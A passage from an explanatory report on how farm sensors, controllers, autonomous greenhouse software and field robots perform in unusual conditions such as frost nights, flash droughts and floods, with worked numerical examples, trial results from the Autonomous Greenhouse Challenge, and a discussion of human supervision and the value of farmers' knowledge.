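| 01:00 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 01:55 | −1.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| 02:00 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.2 |

A grower who plans to start protection at 0°C should do so at 01:00, but the alarm comes at 01:55. Five minutes later the air reaches −2°C, the temperature at which trees in full bloom suffer damage, according to the Slovenian growers' table.

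Even an immediate start would then be too late for a wind machine, a large fan that mixes warmer air from above into the orchard. In *Plant–atmosphere heat exchange during wind machine operation for frost protection*, Boekee, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that a machine in a Dutch pear orchard took at least 15 rotations, or about 75 minutes, to fully mix the air among the trees. To have the air mixed by 02:00, the grower would have to start the machine by 00:45, when the air is at 0.5°C but the app shows 2.3°C.

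On a night that cools by only 0.1°C an hour, the same total delay of 55 minutes causes an error of less than 0.1°C. Delay also does little harm to totals that build up slowly, such as the cold hours beet growers count to judge bolting risk. A station can therefore do well in an ordinary test and still give misleading readings when the temperature changes quickly. Half of Harrison and Burt's 81,462 five-minute averages were within 0.07°C of the reference, but the largest errors were around 2°C.

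The 0.3°C in the example is less certain than the 1.5°C. In calm air at Reading, a screen losing heat to a clear sky cooled below the air temperature and read about 0.1°C too cold on average. That effect could cancel the thermometer's lag, but not the delay in logging and transmission.

Slow thermometers also understate temperature extremes. Burt warns that switching to faster ones affects long-term records, especially daily maxima and minima. A farm that made this switch would cause a distribution shift for a model fitted to the old readings, even if the weather stayed the same.

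### Air temperature and bud temperature

On a clear night, plant tissue can become colder than the air because it radiates heat to the sky. Gorthi, Khot and Hoheisel (2024), of Washington State University, measured this in three sweet cherry orchards in the springs of 2022 and 2023. They inserted thermocouples 0.005 inches thick into flower buds and compared the readings with those from a ventilated air sensor in the orchard. At night the buds averaged 0.75°C colder than the air, and they fell below freezing before the air did. On the frost night described above, that difference would be equivalent to another 22 minutes of delay, and the buds would be at about −2.6°C when the app showed 0°C.

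Gorthi and colleagues also tested a commercial frost sensor, a small disc that imitates a leaf. It averaged 1.75°C below the air temperature and a degree colder than the buds. A grower who relied on it would get an early warning but would run frost protection on some nights when the buds didn't need it.

No single correction to air temperature works for the whole tree. In the pear orchard, Boekee and colleagues found that leaves were colder than the air and petals were close to air temperature, while shoots were usually warmer because they released heat stored during the day. They expect flower buds to change temperature slowly, as shoots do. That may be right, but the cherry buds were still colder than the air on average.

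The temperature that kills a bud is also uncertain. Rutgers University advises growers that it can vary by 2.2–2.8°C at the same growth stage, depending on the weather of the previous few days. This is about three times the average difference between the cherry buds and the air, so even a perfect bud sensor would leave the grower unsure when to act. The difference between bud and air temperature is still worth correcting, because its direction is mostly known. Delay and radiative cooling both make the app's figure too warm on a frost night, while the damage threshold could be wrong in either direction.

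### Flash drought

A flash drought develops within days or weeks, when hot, sunny and often windy weather dries the soil much faster than a lack of rain alone would. Qing, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating flash droughts induced by the joint influence of soil moisture depletion*, searched three global soil-moisture datasets for flash droughts between 2000 and 2020. They counted one when a location's soil moisture fell from above the 40th percentile of its own record to below the 20th, by an average of at least 5 percentile points every five days, and then stayed low for at least 15 days.

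Depending on the dataset, 34–46% of flash droughts developed within five days, and more than 70% within 15. The second figure is less surprising than it looks because the definition excludes slow droughts. The more informative finding is that the share that developed within five days grew over the period, although flash droughts overall didn't become consistently more common.

CIESIN's teaching guide *Flash Drought Multi-Indicator Analysis* uses a satellite greenness index that has one value every 16 days. Most flash droughts could develop completely between two values. In the earlier irrigation example, a maize crop in a heatwave used half its stored water in four and a half days.

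The Evaporative Stress Index (ESI), which Otkin and colleagues studied, responds sooner because it measures heat instead of greenness. Plants short of water evaporate less of it, so their leaves warm up. A model uses the morning rise in surface temperature to estimate how much water the vegetation is losing, then compares this with the amount expected for the weather and the time of year. The researchers also calculated how fast the index was changing. They compared the index and its rate of change with the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map that experts draw from many kinds of evidence.

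| Flash drought | How far the Drought Monitor lagged behind the first sharp fall in ESI |
|---|---|
| Oklahoma and Arkansas, 2000 | 3–5 weeks, for severe drought |
| Southeast Wisconsin, 2002 | 2 weeks, for abnormal dryness |
| Indiana and Ohio, 2007 | Several weeks, for moderate drought |
| Oklahoma and Arkansas, 2011 | Nearly 3 weeks for abnormal dryness, up to a month for severe drought |

In Wisconsin, the index stayed near normal until mid-July, and only its rate of change gave an early warning. The drought was short, but it came during pollination and grain filling and did lasting harm to the maize.

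All four cases were real droughts, so they show that the index can give early warning but not how often it gives a false one. Otkin and colleagues used 12 versions of the rate of change, with different averaging periods and intervals. If each version follows a bell curve, it falls below their warning level of −1 about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 12 does so in an ordinary week would be 88% if the versions were independent, but they overlap heavily, so the chance is somewhere between 16% and 88%.

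In Indiana and Ohio, the index first dropped sharply at the end of April 2007 because a cold spell had delayed the crops. Small plants use little water, so software that doesn't account for growth stage can misclassify a late crop as short of water.

*On the Utility of In-Situ Soil Moisture Observations for Flash Drought* (Ford, 2015) also found that soil moisture probes identified flash droughts in Oklahoma between 2000 and 2013 two to three weeks before the Drought Monitor map did. Ford used soil moisture to define the droughts, so this is better evidence that the map was late than that the probes are reliable.

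Part of the map's delay is deliberate. According to *U.S. Drought Monitor (USDM)*, it comes out on Thursdays with data up to Tuesday morning, so the data are two days old on release and nine days old when the next map appears. Each week's author starts from the previous map, according to USDA. Gary McManus, Oklahoma's state climatologist, said in Oklahoma Farm Report's *Oklahoma Flash Drought Accelerates* that rules also limit how quickly an area can change category. Such rules keep one dry week from changing the map too much, but they delay it most in a flash drought. In the August drought he was describing, coverage of the state still rose from 44% to 93% within a couple of weeks. McManus said that climatologists rely heavily on farmers' reports to correct the map.

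### Soil probes in cracked and flooded ground

Many cheap soil probes measure capacitance, an electrical property, and convert it into water content with a calibration formula. The conversion depends on how much air the soil contains. *Characterization of Low-Cost Capacitive Soil Moisture Sensors for IoT Networks* found in laboratory tests on sand that porosity severely affected the readings. In a drought, clay shrinks and cracks, and a crack beside the probe puts air where the formula requires soil, so the reading may be too dry. When rain fills the crack, the reading may become far too wet while the surrounding clay is still dry.

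*Cover cropping impacts on soil water and carbon in dryland cropping system* describes a trial on cracking clay where researchers chose neutron meters for this reason. The meters count neutrons slowed by the hydrogen in water and average over a sphere of soil up to 15 cm in radius, so a single crack affects the reading less.

Soil moisture sensors are usually calibrated in much more uniform soil than cracked ground. For *A LoRaWAN-Enabled Capacitive Sensor Network for Soil Moisture and Groundwater Monitoring*, researchers dried and sieved loam from the field, packed it into plastic containers and added water up to 35% by volume. This gives a good formula for intact loam within that range, but applying it to cracked soil is extrapolation, as is using a yield model in an unprecedented summer.

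Soil moisture probes can give consistent readings that are still wrong. Researchers can check them by weighing a soil sample before and after drying it in an oven, since the weight lost is the water. *Soil Moisture a Posteriori Measurements Enhancement Using Ensemble Learning* reports 766 such measurements, taken alongside probe readings in potato plots between May and September. Both methods gave reproducible results, but the two sets differed significantly.

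*Uncertainty in Ecohydrological Modeling in an Arid Region Determined with Bayesian Methods* reports an R² of 0.976 between probe readings and weighed samples, but the fitted line had an intercept of −0.039, which is 3.9% of the soil's volume. The sandy loam in the first irrigation example holds usable water equal to 13% of its volume, so a constant error of that size would be 30% of the supply. A tool set to irrigate when half the usable water was gone would instead irrigate when 20% or 80% was gone, depending on the direction of the error.

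*Evaluation of Different Commercial Sensors for the Development of Their Automatic Irrigation* found that one sensor read too high in dry soil, too low after a little water and too high again as the soil got wetter. A constant error is easy to correct once somebody has weighed a few soil samples, but no single adjustment would fix an error that changes direction with moisture.

In the same tests, one sensor closely matched the true water content of saturated soil, so probes are not necessarily least accurate there. But because water content can't rise once the pores are full, even a perfect reading is the same for soil that has just filled and for a field under deep standing water.

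Storms can also interrupt the data. Suppose 60 mm of rain falls, but the gauge loses power after 20 mm. If the software treats the missing hours as dry, its water balance will be 40 mm too low, which is five days' water for a crop that uses 8 mm a day, and it may recommend irrigating a waterlogged field. If nobody corrects the record, a model later trained on it will also learn from data that understate the damaging storm. Satellites that need clear skies work well in a flash drought, which usually brings sunshine, but poorly in a wet, cloudy season such as the French spring of 2016.

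### When a controller acts on old readings

A person who irrigates by hand can remember that yesterday's water hasn't shown up on the probe yet, but a simple controller doesn't track the water it has already applied. If a valve adds 5 mm of water an hour and the probe's readings lag by three hours, the controller closes the valve three hours late and applies 15 mm too much.

Old readings can also make a controller alternate between applying too much water and too little. Suppose a crop uses 8 mm a day and the controller aims to keep 60 mm of water in the soil. Each morning it applies 8 mm, plus any shortfall or minus any excess, based on the previous morning's reading. One hot day has just lowered the soil water to 52 mm.

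| Morning | Actual soil water, mm | Reading, mm | Irrigation, mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 60 | 8 |
| 2 | 52 | 52 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 52 | 16 |
| 4 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| 5 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 68 | 0 |
| 7 | 52 | 60 | 8 |

On the third morning the soil is back at its target, but the controller corrects the same shortfall again. By the seventh morning the cycle is back at its start, and it will repeat indefinitely. Over six days the controller applies 48 mm, exactly what the crop used, so no one could detect the problem from the water bill. With a current reading, one application of 16 mm would have solved the problem.

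The cycle dies out if the controller corrects only half of the difference each day. The soil water then goes from 52 to 52, 56, 60, 62, 62, 61 and 60 mm. However, it recovers more slowly, which could hurt a crop that is already short of water at flowering.

The wind machine in the Dutch pear orchard switched on and off in a similar way, though not necessarily because of old readings. It started automatically when a sensor reading fell to 1°C. On one April night it ran for several short periods as the temperature fluctuated, and on a May night it stopped after two of the 15 rotations it needed. Boekee and colleagues then set it to run continuously for their experiment. A start temperature lower than the stop temperature, or a minimum running time, would prevent such short runs but use some extra fuel.

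### Making up for the delay

Software can estimate the present from an old reading if it also knows what has happened since. Data assimilation does this by combining a model's prediction with a measurement, each weighted according to its expected error:

estimate = prediction + w × (measurement − prediction)

w = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose a water balance predicts 50 mm with a typical error of 6 mm, and a probe reads 62 mm with a typical error of 3 mm. The weight on the probe reading is w = 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.8, so the estimate is 59.6 mm. If the reading is a day old, the software corrects yesterday's prediction, then adds the rain and irrigation since then and subtracts the crop's water use. This would stop the controller in the table from correcting the same shortfall twice.

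The formula that combines predictions with sensor readings usually takes its weights from errors in ordinary conditions. If a crack opens beside the probe and the reading falls to 20 mm, the formula lowers the estimate to 26 mm even if the soil still holds 50 mm. Software can reject readings that are too far from the prediction, but in a flash drought the surprising reading may be right and the prediction wrong, so someone may have to dig into the soil to check.

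Several probes protect against the failure of one, especially if the software uses the middle reading. They help less when they share a cause of error, such as the same cracking clay. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, three probes whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. Location matters too, and *Uncertainties in the determination of water storage changes* cites research showing that some measuring points are unsuitable for estimating the water demand of a larger site.

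Forecasts can warn growers earlier than sensors can. Washington State University offers ten-day forecasts for individual weather stations and daily frost reports, according to Amogi, Schrader and colleagues (2023). For drought, researchers have begun to train neural networks to forecast soil moisture directly, as in *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting* (2026), which covers Europe. These forecasts still depend on recent data. *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation* (2025) found that, of all the weather variables, sunshine in the previous week had the largest effect on soil moisture. A forecast that starts from week-old data would miss the days that matter most, unless a weather forecast fills them in accurately.

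An alarm can also use the rate of change as well as the level. On the frost night, the useful quantity is the time left before damage:

time left = (reading − damaging temperature) ÷ cooling rate − age of reading

At 00:45 the app shows 2.3°C, but the reading is effectively 55 minutes old. At 2°C an hour, the air takes about 130 minutes to cool from 2.3°C to the damaging temperature of −2°C, so 75 minutes remain, exactly the time the wind machine needs. If the air were cooling at 0.5°C an hour, more than seven hours would remain and the grower could wait. An alarm fixed at 2.3°C would go off in both cases.

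With this method, small random errors in the readings become large errors in the rate. If two readings half an hour apart are each off by 0.2°C in opposite directions, the estimated cooling rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8°C an hour, and the time left from 38 to 162 minutes. Measuring the rate over two hours would cut that error by three quarters, but the alarm would respond late if the clouds cleared and the orchard suddenly began to cool faster.

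## Robots and automated greenhouses in unfamiliar conditions

A frost alarm leaves the grower to decide whether to start the wind machine, but in an automated greenhouse, software reads the sensors and adjusts the heating, lamps and irrigation itself, so a mistake can reach the plants before anyone checks it. Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch agricultural university, has tested such software on real crops in four rounds of an international competition, the *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. The university has announced a fifth round for 2026 on the competition's web page.

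In each round, five teams each ran a 96 m² greenhouse compartment, and a sixth compartment served as the reference. The teams' software received sensor readings and sent back targets for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and settings for the lamps and screens. An ordinary greenhouse climate computer then opened windows or ran the heating to reach the targets. People did the planting, pruning and picking.

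| Crop and season | Best team's net profit | Reference's net profit | Teams ahead of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber, August–December 2018 | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 per m² | 1 of 5 |
| Cherry tomato, December 2019–May 2020 | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 per m² | 5 of 5 |
| Lettuce, May–June 2022 | €5.93 per m² | €4.64 per m² | 1 of 5 |
| Dwarf tomato, September–November 2024 | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 per m² per day | 2 of 5, with a third level |

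Dutch growers ran the reference greenhouse in the first two rounds, and the organisers' own algorithm ran it in the fourth. Profits can't be compared between rounds because the organisers changed the prices and the costs they counted.

### Cucumbers and tomatoes against growers

Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*, report that the winning team in the cucumber round, Sonoma, made 17% more profit than the growers, mostly by using its lamps more. It spent €2.08 more per m² on electricity and took in €5.66 more per m² from sales. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, report a 6% increase in top-grade cucumbers.

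The growers had used little artificial light early on because they thought this would prepare the plants for autumn. They lost the fewest young fruits, and for almost the whole season they got the most cucumber from each unit of light. Hemming and colleagues note that growers may keep fewer fruits on the plant than it could carry, in case the weather turns dull. This caution reduces income in a bright autumn but could protect it in a dark one, so a trial in a single autumn can't show whether it is worthwhile.

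Sonoma's software also used less machine learning than the competition's name suggests. The team had built a system that could learn as it ran, but time was short, so the team relied on a policy written by hand from expert knowledge.

The team with the lowest profit, deep_greens, made €7.38 per m². In October it had trouble with its remote-control connection, and its plants received very little water for several days. The harvest dropped and never caught up. Compared with the growers, the team took in €12.06 less and spent €1.74 more, so lost cucumbers reduced its profit far more than its large heating bill did.

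In the tomato round, all five teams made more profit than the growers, even though the growers' harvest was among the largest. The growers used 33.0 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 12.9 for the winning team. At the trial's heating price, the extra heat cost about €2.30 per m², more than half the gap in profit. Shortly before the end, the growers doubled the number of stems, which increased the harvest but gave them the highest labour costs.

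(The published profits are lower than income minus costs by €2.86–4.29 per m². The missing item is probably the young plants. They cost €2.20 each, so the gaps correspond to between 1.3 and 1.95 plants per m², and plants with two stems at those densities roughly match the range of stem densities in the trial. The growers come last with or without this correction.)

Every team kept people involved in its decisions, so the tomato result does not show that software alone beat people. Team members could view the crop through cameras, and they sent the greenhouse staff pruning instructions each week. Hemming and colleagues conclude that no team achieved fully autonomous control.

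Luck could also explain much of the ranking, since each team had only one compartment. If all six compartments were equally well run and only chance separated them, the growers would come first one time in six, so at least one of the five other teams would beat them 83% of the time. One AI team outperforming the growers is therefore weak evidence by itself. The growers' last place in the tomato round is more informative, but it would also happen by chance 17% of the time. The heating figures are more convincing than either ranking because they show where the money went.

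### A winter rehearsal for a summer crop

The lettuce round came closest to testing the software in unfamiliar weather. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes two crops, a practice one planted on 2 February and the one that counted, planted on 3 May. Lamps supplied 50–88% of the light in the practice run. In the second, the days were longer and the sun supplied much more of the light.

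A head of lettuce earned €0.50 if it weighed at least 250 g, €0.40 between 220 and 250 g, and nothing below that. In winter, the algorithms timed the harvest quite accurately, except those of two teams whose lettuces grew poorly and were still far too light at the end. In early summer, all five algorithms harvested five to nine days after their lettuces reached 250 g, while the reference compartment was harvested only one day late.

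The prices gave teams a reason to wait because underweight heads lost value, although extra weight added none. But the same reason applied in winter, so it doesn't explain the change. The algorithms may have carried over assumptions about growth from a season when lamps provided most of the light, although comparing two crops can't prove this. The teams had also revised their software between the two crops, which normally improves results.

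Three teams cut their heating energy by 80–97% between the crops, but the other two teams' algorithms didn't adjust their heating to the season in this way. VeggieMight used the most heating in early summer, yet its compartment was still fairly cool because the software also ventilated heavily. The wasted heating cost only about €0.29 per m², but no alarm would have gone off, since the heating and the windows were both working.

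The organisers discouraged manual interventions by deducting €1 per m² from a team's profit for each one. The five teams intervened nine times during the second crop, or about once every 24 days per compartment. At that rate, a company with 50 such compartments could expect about two interventions a day. Without the charge, a second team, DigitalCucumbers, would have beaten the reference, by €6.39 to €4.64.

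### What the cameras missed

Farm robots and automated greenhouses increasingly rely on cameras to judge the crop. After the lettuce trial, Petropoulou and colleagues tested how well an overhead camera could support decisions on spacing and harvest. They trained a neural network on 23 images in which people had marked every pixel as lettuce or background, then tested it on 12 others from the trial.

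They scored the network by intersection over union, which is the area that the network and the human labels both mark as lettuce, divided by the area that either marks as lettuce. The average of this ratio and the same ratio for the background was 98.2%. The camera's estimates of plant height were also good, with an R² of 0.976 against hand measurements.

The researchers calculated volume from these two accurate measurements, but it was a poor guide to weight. In the last two weeks, the volume levelled off while the lettuces kept gaining weight, because the heads were filling out from the centre. Crowding also caused errors, because overlapping leaves hid each other. When the heads weighed 250 g, the measured volume was 6,705 cm³ per plant in one compartment but 4,844 cm³ in the most crowded one.

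The area per plant multiplied by the greatest height predicted weight better, with an average error of 23 g, and the researchers chose 7,840 cm³ as the signal to harvest. The signal came one to six days before the lettuces reached 250 g in four of the compartments, and on the right day in a fifth. It never came in the most crowded compartment, where a controller relying on it would have let the crop grow past its target weight. The researchers derived the signal from the same crops they checked it on, so errors could be larger with a new variety or season.

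The recognition score didn't reflect these problems because it measured whether the camera could find lettuce, while the grower needed to know how much the lettuce weighed. The trial also used only one variety in one greenhouse and didn't test the network on drought-stunted, flooded or bolted lettuce.

### Two months without access

The fourth round was the strictest test of autonomy. Wageningen University & Research's *Teams from around the world tackle autonomous dwarf tomato cultivation in Bleiswijk* (2024) described the task as growing tomatoes without human intervention. Dwarf tomatoes suit robots because the plants need little handling and the fruit ripens at almost the same time, so one harvest is enough. But growers and researchers had little data on dwarf tomatoes. The teams had training data from a single earlier crop, supplemented by simulators of the greenhouse and the plants.

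According to *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the teams could revise their software for nearly two weeks after planting, but had no access to it from 15 September until harvest. The software controlled climate and irrigation, signalled when staff should move the pots further apart, and set the harvest date. Teams could see the last two days of data on a public dashboard, but the organisers approved an intervention only if the whole crop was at risk or something outside the team's control had gone wrong.

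All the programs ran for more than two months without crashing. They kept running when data arrived late or sensors lost their connection, partly because they sent the climate computer several days of settings in advance. This approach works well for a temperature target, since the climate computer can still open the windows if the day turns hot. It is riskier for lamps and screens, which the software set directly, because a screen position chosen for a cloudy day could be wrong in strong sun.

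The most dangerous failure happened while the software was running. A team called Trigger based its irrigation on a scale that weighed some of the pots. The number of pots on the scale was supposed to change when staff spaced the plants out, and the team had left instructions for this. The algorithm still mishandled the spacing and stopped watering altogether, so the team had to step in.

As a hypothetical example of such a mistake, suppose the software is set up for four pots on the scale but there are six, each weighing a dry 0.8 kg. The scale shows 4.8 kg, and the software divides by four and gets 1.2 kg per pot. If a fully watered pot weighs 1.2 kg, the software would not irrigate. A check for faulty or late readings would find nothing wrong, because the scale is accurate and the data is up to date.

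In the other two interventions, teams moved a harvest date forward. Trigger's team argued that its camera software had misjudged ripeness because the reds appeared differently across its images. The Tomatonuts team harvested about ten days early because it feared damage from whiteflies, although the organisers' pest experts didn't consider them a risk. The algorithm had no data on whiteflies.

Even after these changes, the crop in every compartment was harvested late. Maree and colleagues calculated that harvesting 5–11 days earlier would have been most profitable, raising profit by 17% for the winner and 50% for the runner-up. On its own, the Tomatonuts software would have harvested at least two weeks too late. The team may have been wrong about the whiteflies, but its intervention brought the harvest closer to the most profitable date.

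As with lettuce, the rules penalized an early harvest more than a late one, so some delay was sensible. The researchers also think the right date was hard to judge. A camera above the plants can't see much of the fruit lower down, especially in a dense crop.

The winning team, IDEAS, owed most of its profit to high plant density, averaging 39.7 plants per m² compared with 25.3 in the reference. Its yield was equivalent to 45 kg per m² a year if the grower could repeat the 70-day autumn crop all year round. Commercial cherry tomatoes typically yield 30 kg. The plants had grown into each other by the time the algorithm set a wider spacing, and the staff had difficulty separating them. The profit formula didn't include the cost of this work, but a robot would have had to do it without breaking the stems.

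### Why a greenhouse is an easy place to start

Greenhouse software has several advantages that field robots lack. The building keeps out much of the weather that causes farm software to fail outdoors. Rain doesn't flood the roots or knock the crop over, and the software can compensate for a cold night by turning up the heating. The plants are of one variety, in uniform pots or slabs, with sensors close by.

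A greenhouse protects plants better from cold than from heat. At full power, the fogging system in the cucumber trial could evaporate 330 g of water per m² an hour, which removes about 225 watts of heat per m². Strong midday sun in summer brings in several times as much. The windows have to let out most of the rest, and they can't cool the greenhouse below the outside temperature. They also let carbon dioxide escape, so on sunny days the greenhouse may not reach the carbon dioxide level the software sets.

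The competition has hardly tested this weakness. The crops that counted toward the results grew from mid-August to early December, from mid-December to the end of May, from early May to mid-June, and from early September to late November. None was in the greenhouse between 18 June and 13 August, the height of the Dutch summer. The accounts of the four rounds mention no heatwave or power cut during a trial. According to Maree and colleagues, how to prepare an algorithm for weather extremes, pests and clogged irrigation is an open research question.

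The simulators used for training also leave out some of these dangers. Real data were scarce in 2018, so the organisers generated artificial data with a greenhouse model and a cucumber model. Hemming and colleagues later used the same two models in their analysis. The models assume that plants always have enough water and nutrients and never get pests or diseases, so software trained only on their data would have no examples of a wilting plant. But deep_greens' cucumbers ran short of water, and after fungal spots appeared on another team's plants, that team had to dry the air, which sharply increased its heating.

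More sensors don't necessarily solve this. In the cucumber round, Sonoma's software used only one extra sensor, for leaf wetness, while the team with the most extra sensors finished behind the growers. In 2024, teams found that a camera measuring the plants' fluorescence gave useful signs of stress, but they didn't always know how to respond. Training data on stressed plants and what helped them recover would be more useful than another measurement of stress.

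### From greenhouse cameras to field robots

A weeding robot must make the same kind of judgement as the lettuce camera, but outdoors and while moving. Sunlight changes from hour to hour, and a new field may have a different soil colour, crop variety and mix of weeds. As with yield models, a test on randomly chosen images can miss these problems, so developers should hold out whole fields and seasons for testing.

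A small drop in a weeding robot's recognition accuracy can lead it to destroy thousands more crop plants. Suppose a sugar-beet field has 100,000 plants per hectare and the robot mistakes 1% of them for weeds. It destroys 1,000 plants per hectare, which the grower may never notice. If drought stunts the beet and the error rate rises to 15%, it destroys 15,000 per hectare. An error rate averaged over many normal fields could hide this damage.

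A robot can also identify a plant correctly and still take the wrong action. If it has learned to spare sugar beet and remove weeds, it will probably leave a bolted beet standing, although the grower wants the plant removed before it sheds its seeds. If developers add pictures of bolters to the training data under the label "beet", the robot will leave them standing more consistently. It needs a separate category for bolters, or an instruction that depends on the plant's stage of growth.

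When wind or rain flattens a crop, which is called lodging, the stems no longer stand in rows. A robot that steers by the rows may then lose its way even if it recognises every plant. Standing water can also hide the rows and reflect the sky. A farmer considering a robot should therefore ask for its results in fields with lodged crops or standing water, separately from the average.

### Rescuing a machine and noticing a mistake

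People who supervise automated machines get stopped machines going again and notice when running ones are doing the wrong thing. All three interventions in the dwarf tomato trial were of the second kind. The software never crashed, but one team saw that its plants were getting no water, and two teams objected to the harvest date.

Remote supervisors can help a robot in trouble more easily than they can notice that it is in trouble. Suppose a tractor stops whenever its camera detects an object it can't identify, then sends a picture to a supervisor, who decides whether it can go on. If each tractor stops once every two hours and each case takes six minutes, ten tractors need 30 minutes of attention an hour, which one person can manage. In a drought, dust might make each tractor stop every half hour. The ten tractors would then need 120 minutes of attention an hour, which is more than one person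 can give.

A supervisor's machines may all need help at once, because they may all be working in the same dust. If a company hires only enough supervisors for an average day, its machines will have to wait a long time for help in an unusual season. Waiting is usually safe for a tractor, though it may miss a day of good sowing weather. Greenhouse plants can't safely wait for water, so a greenhouse controller needs a safe default as well as a way to call for help.

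A machine that is doing the wrong job doesn't alert anyone, so the damage continues until someone checks it. If a weeding robot covers half a hectare an hour and destroys 15% of the beet, it destroys 7,500 plants an hour. With an inspection every four hours, a mistake that starts at a random time lasts two hours on average and destroys 15,000 plants. Halving the time between inspections would halve the average loss.

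The usual measure of autonomy, interventions per hour or per hectare, counts only the problems that somebody acted on. A robot that mistook every stunted beet for a weed could finish the field without any intervention. The measure also depends on the rules for approving interventions. In 2024 the teams intervened about once every 106 days per compartment, compared with once every 24 days in the lettuce trial, but the organisers had also made interventions much harder to get approved. An intervention rate is useful only alongside a count of the damage that inspectors found afterwards.

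Some silent mistakes are easy to catch with a check that doesn't depend on the main software. For example, a separate program that sent an alert if the crop had received no water by noon on a sunny day, whatever the scale showed, would have caught Trigger's irrigation failure. The late harvests would have been harder to catch because the crops looked healthy, and someone would have had to pick and weigh a few plants to learn they were ready. Maree and colleagues point out that staff regularly inspected the greenhouses during the trial and fixed the technical problems they saw. A fully autonomous greenhouse would have to do that work too.

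## What farmers and advisers add, and when a system should defer to them

Greenhouse staff could see when pots had no water. Outdoors, there is more to notice and there are fewer sensors to record it. A farmer or adviser may know something the data lacks, work out what a new situation will do to the crop, or know which losses the farm could survive. But people also make predictable mistakes, so deferring to them doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

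### Facts that are missing from the data

The maize variety in Malawi and the saturated soil in Alabama were facts that farmers could have supplied. The value of such a fact depends on whether it would change the decision. Suppose maize is wilting, either because the soil is dry or because waterlogged roots are short of oxygen. Irrigation saves 100 per hectare if the soil is dry and costs 200 if it is waterlogged. If dry soil causes 70% of wilting, irrigating without looking is worth, on average,

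0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

A farmer who checks the soil first and irrigates only if it is dry gains 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. The check is therefore worth 60, which is called the expected value of perfect information.

*KrishokChat* (2026), a set of Bengali farm questions for testing chatbots, uses this measure to rank six facts that a farmer's question may lack, so that the chatbot asks for the most useful one. But the ranking depends on the probabilities. If waterlogging caused only 2% of wilting in past seasons, checking the soil would be worth only 4, and an app might ask about something else even in a flood year, when it should ask about the soil.

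Information from many farmers can also reveal a problem that no sensor measures. Ama Krushi, a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha, sends local pest advice based on how many farmers in an area have asked about a pest.

### Reasoning about a new situation

An agronomist who has never seen a flood at a particular stage of crop growth can still reason that roots need oxygen and that draining the field will help. Ama Krushi provides some evidence that such advice is useful. It sends farmers weekly recorded messages and adds advice in bad weather, such as to drain fields or reapply fertiliser after a flood. Local agronomists also answer farmers' recorded questions within 48 hours.

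*Customized Digital Advice Can Help Farmers Reduce Crop Loss* (2025) describes a randomized trial of the service with 13,675 rice farmers in 2021 and 2022. It was published by Precision Development (PxD), which built the service with the state government. The main results come from a survey of 5,204 of the farmers. Those with access harvested 4.1% more rice on average, and 9.4% more in areas hit by short bursts of excess rain in 2021. In areas short of rain in 2022, the share of farmers who lost more than half their crop was 21% lower among those with access. Where the Mahanadi River flooded severely that year, the service made no difference.

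The researchers chose to examine weather-hit areas after seeing how much the service reduced severe losses overall, so the results for those areas are weaker evidence than the averages. In the full paper, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) used satellite measures of plant growth to check that biased survey answers didn't explain the main findings. But the comparison group had no access to the service, so the trial shows that timely advice helps in bad weather, not whether agronomists reason better than a model.

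Experts can also reason their way to the wrong answer, as those who trusted fungicides to protect the French wheat of 2016 did.

### Losses the farm can survive

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first monsoon rains are a false start. Sowing now earns an extra 100 per hectare if the rain continues and loses 150 if it stops. The average gain is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25, so a household with a salary from outside farming might sensibly sow, but one that couldn't afford to buy seed twice might sensibly wait.

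A forecaster doesn't know which household is which. Aitken and colleagues show mathematically that farmers in such a mixed group do better with a reliable probability than with a yes-or-no message derived from it. A message such as "No onset expected in the next two weeks" leaves out the probability that both households need.

This also makes advice hard to evaluate. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may harvest less in a season without drought, but the choice could still have been right. Aitken and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions after a forecast, rather than one season's profits. This test only works if farmers understand the forecast, since a misleading message can also change decisions.

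### Too much weight on last season

The average grower has about 40 seasons to make changes, according to Nebraska Corn's *TAPS Where Nebraska Farmers Test New Practices Without the Risk*. A disaster with a 5% chance each year would strike twice in that time on average, and about one grower in eight would never see it. Growers are therefore as short of examples as the models are, and they may give the most recent one too much weight.

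Che, Feng and Hennessy (2020), in *Recency effects and participation at the extensive and intensive margins*, studied US crop insurance from 2001 to 2017. Farmers bought more insurance after payouts, and the increase was largest in the year after a loss. Some of this could be reasonable, because a payout shows that the policy works. Nutsugah (2025), in *Recency Effect of Weather Shocks on Fertilizer Adoption*, found that recent weather also affected how much fertiliser Nigerian maize farmers used, and that a shortage of cash could not fully explain the effect.

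In the earlier orchard example, frost protection cost 500 per hectare and saved a crop worth 10,000, so it paid when the risk of frost was above 5%. Suppose the true risk is 8%, and the grower gives last season as much weight as the whole long-term record. After a season without frost, the grower estimates the risk at (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4% and leaves the orchard unprotected. After a season with frost, the estimate is (100 + 8) ÷ 2 = 54%, so the grower protects it. The grower therefore goes without protection in 92% of seasons, and in those seasons loses an average of 800 per hectare to frost instead of spending 500 on protection.

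Giving recent seasons extra weight can be sensible when the climate is changing. The mistake is to let a single season outweigh the rest.

### Comparisons of growers and tools

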